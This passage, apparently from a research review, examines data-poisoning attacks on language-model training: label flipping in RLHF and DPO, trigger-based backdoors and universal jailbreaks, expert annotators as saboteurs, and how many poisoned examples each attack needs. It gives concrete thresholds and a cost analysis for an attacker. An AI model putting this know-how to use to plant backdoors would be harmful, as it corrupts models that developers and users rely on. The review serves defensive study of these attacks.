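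A hostile annotator would struggle to select the most useful comparisons to flip, because doing so requires the full dataset and a copy of the developer's model trained on clean labels. The most useful comparisons also differ between models. Those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, which shared 22% of their top 0.5% with each other. An expert who doesn't know whose model the work is for, as at Mercor, could not choose flips this way and would have to flip about 4% of the dataset at random. A specialist who supplies 5% of a project's data would then have to corrupt most of their work instead of a tenth of it.

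The same experiments strongly support the argument about triggers. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels even when they chose them carefully, and they call that impractical. Flipping random labels with a trigger worked better than flipping carefully chosen labels without one.

### A small share without a trigger

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) nevertheless succeeded without a trigger by adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset. Their attacker wrote new answers as well as choosing winners, which is closer to an expert annotator's work. The attack also had the narrower aim of making the model mention a particular subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively.

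Honest answers to unrelated questions seldom mention Coca-Cola. As a result, few honest labels address whether mentioning it makes an answer better, and the topic itself can serve as a rare trigger. A safety dataset, by contrast, contains many honest labels about general harmfulness.

The researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from votes on Reddit, and 2,000 (4.6%) to 44,000 from HH-RLHF. They trained FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that is now several generations old. They used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In this method, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate those picks in the next round of training.

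Poisoning barely changed the reward model's agreement with honest labels, which stayed at 71.8% on HH-RLHF and went from 72.6% to 72.7% on the Reddit data. But when the HH-RLHF reward model compared poisoned answers with the good answers they imitated, it scored the poisoned one higher in 88% of cases, up from 22% before the poisoning.

Repeated training then amplified the preference. In one case, the model spoke favourably of refugees in 3% of its answers after SFT, 20% after one round of best-of-N, 79% after two and nearly 100% after three. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions kept rising and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded, and five of the six failures were attempts to make the model speak negatively.

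But the 1% figure understates how much data was poisoned, because the attacker's answers also went into the SFT data, where they made up 5.1% of the Reddit set and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF set. The poisoned SFT data mattered because a reward can only strengthen a tendency the model already has. Every attack succeeded if the model mentioned the subject as intended in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. When the researchers used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely selected the kind the attacker wanted until most of the candidates were of that kind. An attacker who could poison only one of the two stages would have a harder task.

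Using less poisoned data also made the attack less precise. With half as many poisoned comparisons in HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored the attacker's answer above the good original 86% of the time, but it became much less sensitive to tone. The share of cases in which it scored a good answer above one that mentioned the subject in the wrong tone fell from 79% to 21%.

Users would soon notice a successful attack of this kind, such as a chatbot that praises Coca-Cola in reply to a question about wrinkles. This is the practical reason for an attacker to want a trigger.

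### How the effect grows with the rate and the model

The broadest comparison is *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 22 open models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In the main test, the researchers poisoned a random 3% of HH-RLHF. They added a short, ordinary sentence to the prompts as a trigger and had a language model rewrite the preferred answers to mention one of four subjects, including Tesla and Starbucks. Because the examples were picked at random, the attacker didn't need to see the whole dataset. An annotator who writes both prompts and answers could do the same.

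Success was measured as the rise, in percentage points, in the share of triggered answers that mentioned the subject. Averaged over the four subjects, the rise ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. It also varied widely between subjects for the same model. Llama-2-7B gained 4 points for Tesla and 95 for Starbucks. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two points of a clean one. At 3%, the same attack can make a model mention the subject in nearly every triggered answer or have almost no effect, and an annotator would have little idea beforehand which to expect.

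The choice of trigger made as much difference. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, success ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers at the same poisoning rate. Phrases out of place in the conversation did best, while one common polite word scored only 7 points. This fits the argument about unopposed labels, since unpoisoned prompts must contain the polite word often and the odd phrases almost never. But odd phrases may also be easier for a network to detect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

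Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, average attack success was 8 points at half a billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. The largest model dates from 2024 and is small compared with today's leading systems, so these trends are weak evidence about them.

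Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla it was

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of triggered answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate, both written as fractions. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. The formula gives these values:

| Poisoning rate | Predicted share of answers mentioning Tesla |
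|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their own formula suggests that half a percent does almost nothing and that the effect becomes serious only at several percent, where it climbs very fast. The formula also fits the results only roughly. At a 3% poisoning rate, it predicts that 6.5% of Qwen-1.5-14B's answers would mention Tesla, yet the main test found a rise of 65 percentage points.

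Their second test lowered the quality of triggered answers by flipping labels on 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback. Helpfulness fell sharply in every model, while honesty fell only slightly. In a variation, they used the current year as the trigger and poisoned the comparisons that contained either of two years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score dropped from 63 to about 27 for those years. It was also low for the next two years, at 28 and 32, even though they had never appeared in training. Earlier years were unaffected. An attacker therefore doesn't need to supply an example of every trigger. But the researchers had also put earlier years into all the honest prompts, which no single annotator could do.

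Changing the training algorithm helped only a little. On Llama-2-7B, the attack's average success was 30 points with DPO and 29 with a variant designed to cope with wrong labels. IPO, which limits overfitting, did best of the five algorithms, reducing it to 23.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that a model can learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. The experiment adapts Fu and colleagues' method and poisons 10% of the comparisons so that prompts about a certain topic lead the model to express a negative view of AI. The attack success rate on new prompts rose for both models tested, but by less than their learned preferences would suggest. DPO only has to make the attacker's answer more likely than the alternative, and that answer can still be too unlikely for the model to write often.

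### The fewest flips that could work

Experiments can't establish the minimum number of label flips an attack needs, because an untested choice of labels might work with fewer. Two papers approach the problem mathematically. Both study an attacker who can see and change every label but cannot change the prompts or answers.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from a reward model like InstructGPT's. A network turns each prompt and answer into a list of n numbers, called features, and a final layer combines them into a score. Their main theorems keep the network fixed and train only the final layer. Let Φ be a table with one column for each comparison, containing the differences between the two answers' features. Let θ list the probability, for each comparison, that an annotator prefers the first answer, and let p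 list the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Training on the Bradley–Terry loss ends when

Φθ = Φp

The labels affect the reward model only through Φθ, which contains just n numbers. Two sets of labels that give the same Φθ therefore train the same reward model. When there are more comparisons than features, many such sets exist, and the attacker can use the one closest to the honest labels.

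An attacker can flip fewer comparisons by choosing ones whose answers differ more. For example, if the score depended only on an answer's length, flipping one comparison whose answers differ by 200 words would have the same effect as flipping two whose answers differ by 100 words each, provided the longer answer had lost in all three comparisons.

Kusaka and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set is a convex optimisation problem, a kind that standard software solves reliably. They also prove limits on the cost. Write d for the changes to the label probabilities in the attacker's original plan, and Pd for the part of those changes that the features can register. If cost is the total change in the probabilities, then

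minimum cost ≥ (sum of the squares of Pd) / (largest absolute entry of Pd)

The smallest set of flipped labels that achieves an attacker's goal is never larger than the set the attacker first planned, and it can be much smaller when the comparisons far outnumber the features. A developer who lets an untrusted person label k comparisons should therefore expect more damage than k casually chosen flips would cause. In experiments, the method for finding these smaller sets substantially reduced the number of flips that existing attacks needed, especially when the dataset was large relative to the number of features.

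These guarantees depend on idealised conditions. They assume that the attacker can lower a label's probability, for example from 80% to 65%, whereas a real annotator can only flip the label or leave it alone. They also assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the average loss. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. The calculation also relies on fixed features, which change when developers train the whole network, as they usually do.

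Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They simplify the language model so that each answer has fixed features and training adjusts only their weights. In this setting, flipping a label changes the pull on the weights by the same amount whatever the model has already learned. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the honest label pulls toward it with strength 0.27 and the flipped label pulls away from it with strength 0.73, a total change of 1. At a two-point lead, the strengths are 0.12 and 0.88, which also add up to 1.

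The attacker's task is then to find flips whose fixed effects add up to the right total. Let g be the pull that the training objective, with honest labels, would exert on a model already at the attacker's target, and let ε be the amount of pull the attacker can leave uncancelled. Yang and colleagues prove that

number of flips ≥ (size of g − ε) / 2β

because one flip can cancel at most 2β. If β is 0.1, the pull has size 20 and the attacker needs an exact match, no attack with fewer than 100 flips can succeed.

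A hundred flips may not be enough either. Flips act only in the directions that the existing comparisons provide, so some targets may be unreachable with any number of flips. Deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that handles every case, so Yang and colleagues assume that a working set exists. A developer can use the same mathematics to certify that a given number of flips cannot reach a given target. In experiments on artificial data and on features from the Reddit dataset, success depended heavily on how the comparisons' features were arranged. One of Yang and colleagues' two methods worked much better when the comparisons were less similar to each other.

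The bound also helps explain why attacks that use triggers need so few flipped comparisons. If the target changes the model's behaviour in general, every honest comparison adds to the pull against the attacker, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles the number of flips required. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues for attackers who add new comparisons: the number they need grows in proportion to the dataset. But if the target differs from the clean model only on triggered prompts, and those prompts have features of their own, honest comparisons without the trigger add nothing to that pull, however many there are. Only the honest comparisons that contain the trigger count, along with the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

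Real networks don't fully separate prompts that contain the trigger from prompts that don't. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average answer grew from 62 tokens to 71 even without the trigger. When the two kinds of prompt share features like this, honest labels on ordinary prompts can still work against the backdoor.

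## The case that training resists small amounts of poison

In RLHF, the reward model only scores answers and another model writes them, so an annotator who corrupts the reward model has not yet corrupted the model that users talk to. People who doubt that a little poison is enough accept that a few hundred false labels can distort the scores on triggered prompts, but they argue that, because of this separation, most of the distortion never affects what the second model writes.

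The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment that the other side also cites. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5% of the labels badly damaged a reward model, but that getting a working backdoor into the final model required poisoning about 5%.

### The attacker as annotator

Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an ordinary annotator in a process like the one Anthropic described in 2022. The annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful and adds a secret trigger at the end. A model without safety training returns two answers, and the annotator marks the more harmful one as better. The annotator can't edit the answers and has no part in the reinforcement learning that follows.

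Rando and Tramèr wanted to create a universal jailbreak, a trigger that makes the model comply with any harmful request, even on subjects the poisoned data never covered. Without the trigger, the model should still refuse. This aim was more ambitious than making answers longer or getting the model to mention a brand.

Collecting fresh labels for a full RLHF run was too expensive, so the researchers simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 comparisons. In that dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the answers, which is the access this attack requires. They picked conversations at random, added the trigger to the prompts and flipped the labels.

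The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones. The attack then had to survive two more phases of training. A reward model was trained on the poisoned comparisons, and then PPO trained the language model against that reward model, reusing the same prompts.

### An early break and a late one

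The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Labels poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
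| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5% with only 212 poisoned conversations. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the data.

But 42.5% accuracy is not far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Poisoning 0.5% of the data therefore replaced the 7B model's preference for safe answers on triggered prompts with a weak preference for harmful ones. A reward model that is right 73% of the time would be right about 27% of the time if it reversed every ranking, and the 7B model came close to that only when about 5% of the data was poisoned. The reward model also grew more confident in its wrong rankings as the poisoning rate rose.

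Neither the trigger nor the choice of examples mattered much at this stage. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, gave similar results. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations was less effective than random poisoning at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and more effective at 3%.

Rando and Tramèr tested the final models on 224 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring, so only the answer could affect the result. The universal backdoor appeared at 5% poison, or about 2,100 conversations, and grew stronger at 10%. In their published samples, models trained with 4% poison still refuse triggered requests. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

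This difference matters to an attacker inside a vendor. In a workforce of 40 people who share the labelling equally, each supplies 2.5% of the data. One person could poison 0.5% by falsifying a fifth of their work. Reaching 5% would take two people who falsified everything. Rando and Tramèr say a 5% rate might be impractical.

Two variations succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate. The first made a second pass through the data during PPO. Training then included about 2,550 triggered prompts, counting repeats, but the backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5%, which included 2,100. The second poisoned only conversations about murder. It worked well on that subject and spread little to others. The 5% threshold is therefore lower when the developer trains for longer or the attacker targets a single subject.

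The measurement is also fairly coarse. Rando and Tramèr compared distributions of reward scores and did not report an attack success rate, so a backdoor that worked on a few triggered prompts in a hundred could have gone unnoticed at the lower poisoning rates. Average scores can also miss odd behavior. Some models trained with 10% poison answered harmful requests that lacked the trigger with only an ellipsis. A person trying out the model would have noticed this, but the average harmlessness score stayed level.

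### Fine-tuning alone

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with SFT alone. Even when 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned, the trigger did not elicit harmful answers to new prompts and topics. They concluded that PPO makes the backdoor both hard to plant and universal.

That conclusion has not held up well. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 refusal examples in their SFT data, newer models complied with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests from a separate test set, but almost never complied without the trigger.

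The data may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues replaced clear refusals with full compliance. Rando and Tramèr used chat replies from 2022, and in many of those comparisons the two answers differ only slightly, so the poisoned examples gave a much weaker training signal. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The argument that training resists poison applies to preference labels followed by PPO, not to expert-written answers used directly for SFT.

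### Why PPO is hard to poison

In SFT, a saboteur writes the answer that the language model learns to imitate, whereas in PPO the language model writes its own answers. The reward model can therefore reward a harmful answer only after the language model has produced one. Researchers call this the exploration problem, and a simplified calculation shows that it can be a large obstacle.

Suppose that on a triggered prompt the model gives a harmful answer with probability q and a safe one otherwise. Let Δ be the number of points by which the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer higher. The average reward is then qΔ plus a constant. Training changes q through its log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds is

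PPO pull = q(1 − q)Δ

An SFT example that contains the harmful answer has a pull of 1 − q on the same log-odds. PPO's pull is this amount multiplied by qΔ, so when harmful answers are rare, SFT's pull is at its strongest and PPO's is close to zero.

| Chance of a harmful answer (q) | Pull of one SFT example | Average pull of one PPO answer (Δ = 1) | Harmful answers expected from 212 triggered prompts |
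|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 106 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.2 |

If the model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and writes one answer to each of 212 triggered prompts, there is an 81% chance that it never produces a harmful one. PPO then has no harmful answer to reinforce, however badly the poison has distorted the reward model. With 2,126 triggered prompts, that chance falls to 12%. These figures indicate only the scale of the problem, because real PPO is more complicated and a network doesn't treat answers as simply harmful or harmless.

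Even when a harmful answer turns up, the attack needs the reward model to score it highly. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the 7B reward model scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of triggered comparisons, so a harmful answer would often lose reward instead of gaining it. At 5%, the reward model favors the harmful answer much more reliably in such comparisons.

The KL penalty then limits how far the behaviour can spread. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, the odds of the harmful answer grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). An answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand tries reaches even odds only if

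Δ = β · log 999 ≈ 6.9β

This means a lead of 0.7 points if β is 0.1 and about 3.5 points if β is 0.5. A reward model that scores harmful answers only slightly and unreliably higher is unlikely to give them that lead.

Training rewards safe answers on nearly all the other prompts. The network uses the same parameters for triggered and ordinary prompts, so this probably makes harmful answers rarer on triggered prompts too.

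Adding more poison eases several of these difficulties. Rando and Tramèr note that it makes the reward model more confident and puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the model more chances to find the harmful behaviour. In their set-up, more poison also meant more harmful answers in the SFT data, which may have raised q before PPO began. These effects could help explain why the backdoor appeared fairly suddenly between 4% and 5%.

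They also suggest that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels because honest annotators disagree so often, and that the same tolerance might absorb malicious labels. This explanation is less convincing because the reward model is the part that learns directly from the labels. A tolerance for bad labels should have protected it first, yet it was the part that broke at 0.5%.

### Evidence for the exploration account

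If exploration is the main obstacle, an attack should become much easier once the model already has some tendency to misbehave. Sanderson and colleagues got results that fit this prediction, using the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr with newer models, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Flipping 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect by itself. When they also poisoned the SFT data with the same trigger, the attack succeeded on the larger models, and poisoning as little as 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22, could be enough. The combined attack failed on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

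The attack needed the same trigger in both the SFT data and the preference data. When one attacker poisoned 1% of the SFT refusal examples and another flipped 3% of the preference labels using a different trigger, neither trigger had much effect after PPO. One person who works on both kinds of data could therefore achieve far more than two saboteurs who don't know about each other.

Exploration also explains why Wang and colleagues could use PPO to lengthen a model's answers. Every model writes some longer answers, so PPO had plenty of examples to reward from the start. Baumgärtner and colleagues' best-of-N attacks likewise relied on a tendency the model had already learned from the SFT data. PPO seems to resist attacks that introduce behaviour a model almost never shows, but to protect much less against attacks that exaggerate what it already does.

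The two studies of universal jailbreaks disagree on whether the attack works when the SFT data is clean. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that it does, but they give no figures. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect at 5% poisoning. They used different models and judged success by reading the answers, so the results are not directly comparable. If the newer result is the better guide, an attacker who can reach only the preference labels needs to poison more than 5% of them.

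None of this guarantees that training will resist small amounts of poison. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) observes that learning from human preferences still lacks a strong theory of robustness to poisoning. The exploration argument explains why small attacks tend to fail under PPO, but it doesn't establish a poisoning rate below which every attack must fail.

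### A preference that the model rarely acts on

DPO has no exploration problem because the training data includes the attacker's chosen answer, and some attacks on DPO need much less poison. Even so, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows that a model's behaviour can shift far less than its learned preference.

The researchers started with two public models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that had already undergone SFT on HH-RLHF. They trained each model with DPO for one pass over a set of comparisons, 10% of which were poisoned. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence rather than a special phrase. In each poisoned comparison, the two answers conveyed similar information, but the winning answer also expressed a negative view of AI.

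| Model | Poisoned training pairs where the attacker's answer was likelier, before and after DPO | Negative answers to new prompts about AI, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Both models learned the preference almost perfectly on the training pairs, but Qwen showed it in only one of 14 new answers. The paper suggests that this is because DPO rewards making the attacker's answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For example, the DPO loss improves if training makes the attacker's answer half as likely and the rejected answer a thousand times less likely, even though the model is now less likely to write what the attacker wanted. SFT instead directly raises the probability of the attacker's answer. The paper's SFT attacks, on other tasks and with two other models of about three and four billion parameters,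 succeeded 82% to 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%.

The comparison between the two columns has a weakness, because the preference figures come from pairs that the models trained on and the success rates come from new prompts. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the models memorised training pairs without learning much about AI as a subject. Measuring the preference on new pairs would distinguish this possibility from the paper's explanation. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

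Other DPO attacks have worked far better with less poison, including some of Fu and colleagues' at 3%. The low rates of 30% and 7% show that an attack through preference labels can fail to produce the behaviour even when much of the data is poisoned. However, the attacker's target and choice of model can greatly change the result.

A success rate of 30% may also be enough for some purposes. Someone using a trigger to get a forbidden answer can try again, and if the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about two-thirds of the time. A backdoor that has to work the first time, such as one meant to insert a flaw into a single important program, would need a higher rate.

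### Rewards that need no outside labels

RLVR offers a simpler reason for optimism. Sanderson and colleagues argue that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used with automatic checks, is essentially robust to preference poisoning by design because it uses no outside preference labels that a hostile annotator could flip. Instead, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours those that score above the rest of the group.

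The exploration problem applies here too. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers would appear in only about 1.6% of groups of 16.

But this argument covers only preference labels, and people still supply the tasks and checks for RLVR. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data can plant a jailbreak backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues also assume that a single trusted organisation runs the training. They mention an attack on GRPO in a decentralised system, where untrusted computers supplied some of the answers. And where RLVR follows SFT and DPO, as in Tülu 3, a saboteur could still poison those earlier stages.

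### How far the result carries to current models

Only some of the limits that Rando and Tramèr list on their experiment favor the attacker. Two that do are their assumptions that nobody checked the labels and that PPO reused the prompts from the reward model's data. If a developer takes the PPO prompts from elsewhere, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a rare trigger may never appear during PPO. The reward model's backdoor would then stay inactive, however many labels the attacker had flipped.

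The attack was probably also harder because the comparisons came from an existing dataset, so the answers in them were not written by the models under attack. In a live project, an annotator judges answers from the developer's own model and can try different prompts to find ones that draw out harmful replies. False labels would then apply to answers the model actually gives, the ones PPO is likely to encounter. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that the attack might behave differently with live data collection.

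The training was also delicate. They had to adjust settings such as the KL penalty and add examples of garbled text to the reward model's data, and some of the models still wrote poor answers. The 5% threshold is therefore a rough estimate, and better-tuned training could raise or lower it.

There is little reason to think larger models resist poisoning better. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack, only the smallest model resisted. All of these models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and neither study can show whether the pattern continues at that scale.

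More reinforcement learning probably helps the attacker. In the simplified calculation above, a model that wrote one answer to each of 212 triggered prompts would most likely never produce a one-in-a-thousand behaviour. With 16 answers to each prompt, it would do so three or four times on average. More passes through the data would add further chances, which fits the success of the 3% attack after a second pass. But a model that starts with stronger safety training should give fewer harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

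The sources of data have also changed. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it uses information from human trainers and outside partners, and increasingly uses synthetic data. Annotators have less influence over data that a model generates from scratch, but rewriting human examples may not remove the poison. When three language models paraphrased poisoned test questions in the BenchDoor study, triggers made of rare tokens disappeared every time, but triggers based on the subject of the question survived in more than 99% of cases. Paraphrasing would therefore probably remove the kind of odd phrase that Rando and Tramèr used, but not a backdoor tied to a topic.

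The growing trade in expert-written answers is a more serious problem for the optimistic view. In Rando and Tramèr's study, the annotator judged answers but could not directly control their wording, and much of PPO's resistance depends on that restriction. A doctor or programmer who writes SFT examples can show the model the unwanted behaviour directly. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that if the same person also supplies preference labels, a few dozen SFT examples could make the poisoned labels far more effective.

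### What developers have claimed

Developers' public statements offer only limited support for the idea that their training resists poison. In 2025 Anthropic discussed an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a narrow backdoor in models learning to predict text. According to CoinGeek's *Bad samples can poison any AI model, study finds*, Anthropic noted that real attackers would face additional challenges, such as designing poison that resists post-training. That remark is about post-training as an obstacle to poison from an earlier stage, and it doesn't cover a saboteur who works on the post-training data.

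In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately trained misaligned models for research and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In one project, it needed heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, and then more training to stop the model from readily revealing it. Anthropic took these results as some evidence that small deviations in training are unlikely to create a model with a consistent harmful goal.

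However, a backdoor needs only one behaviour in one situation, not a consistent goal. The same report predicts that backdoors from deliberate poisoning will be "especially difficult to catch". It adds that some safeguards might work less well against a skilled human attacker, because the poisoned data could include detailed instructions for the model to follow.

The report also paid little attention to annotators. Anthropic acknowledged in a later report that its February assessment had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The later report described how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in those platforms to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. Nobody reported that the contractors had altered any training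 data.

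## Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of examples?

Most of the thresholds from experiments on human feedback are percentages. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model by falsifying 0.5% of its labels, but needed about 5% for a backdoor to persist through PPO. They ran every test on one dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, so their results can't show whether the share or the number of falsified labels matters. The difference matters when the dataset grows, because collecting more clean data makes the attack harder only if the attacker needs a fixed share. If a fixed number is enough, the extra data gives no protection, and one annotator may be able to carry out the attack.

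In Rando and Tramèr's data, 0.5% was 212 labels, which would be 0.02% of a million. If we assume that an annotator completes 30 comparisons a day, we can compare the two positions in working days for one person, though the true rate will vary with the task.

| What the attack needs | Labels out of 42,500 | Working days | Labels out of 1,000,000 | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the labels | 212 | 7 | 5,000 | 167 |
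| 5% of the labels | 2,125 | 71 | 50,000 | 1,667 |
| 212 labels, whatever the total | 212 | 7 | 212 | 7 |
| 2,125 labels, whatever the total | 2,125 | 71 | 2,125 | 71 |

If an attacker had to falsify 5% of a million labels, the work would take one person more than six years, or 28 saboteurs about 60 days if each falsified every label they produced. One patient person could carry out the attack alone if it needed only 2,125 false labels.

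### What clean examples do to a backdoor

A simple calculation shows when each rule would hold. Take SFT, and let q be the chance that the model gives the attacker's answer to a triggered prompt. Each poisoned example raises the log-odds of that answer by a(1 − q), where a depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose that each clean example lowers the log-odds by a small amount b, and that m clean examples come between one poisoned example and the next. The net change per poisoned example is then

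a(1 − q) − bm

If b is zero, m has no effect. Raising the probability of the attacker's answer from 0.1% to 50% takes about 7.9/a poisoned examples, or 79 if a is 0.1, in a dataset of any size. But if b is 0.001, with the same a, the attacker's answer can't become more likely than not once m passes 50, so the attacker has to supply about 2% of the data, however large the dataset is.

Real training is more complicated than this calculation, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is about how much clean examples affect what the model does on triggered prompts. People who think the number of poisoned examples matters believe the effect is negligible, while those who think the share matters believe it adds up. Researchers can test this by keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed and adding clean data.

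### 250 documents

The largest test of this kind, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

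The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure its effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, so random words score far higher than ordinary prose. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

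Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The UK AI Security Institute noted in its announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, that earlier work had assumed an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data.

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant across model sizes because two effects cancel. Larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, while the extra clean text they are trained on makes it harder to learn. Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still predicted the attack's success, although less consistently in small models than in large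 ones.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training updates the model once per batch of examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates. If so, an annotator's few bad examples are more effective when they are scattered through a huge dataset than when many of them share a batch.

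Little of this transfers directly to annotation. Annotators don't usually write pretraining text, and producing nonsense is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it before any post-training.

### The closest test to expert annotation

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments use data like the example answers that annotators write. The researchers acknowledge that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but say that there has been less research on how practical this would be than on how practical it is to poison web data.

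Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request carried a trigger and received a full answer. They varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The hundredfold increase made very little difference to the attack's success. The models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger, and mostly refused those with a phrase that resembled it.

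Their formula for the results, with n for the total number of examples and k for the poisoned ones, is

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives these values:

| Total examples | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% |

An attacker needs more poisoned examples as the amount of data grows, but only three or four more for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact numbers.

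The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that switched the answer to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5 than on Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

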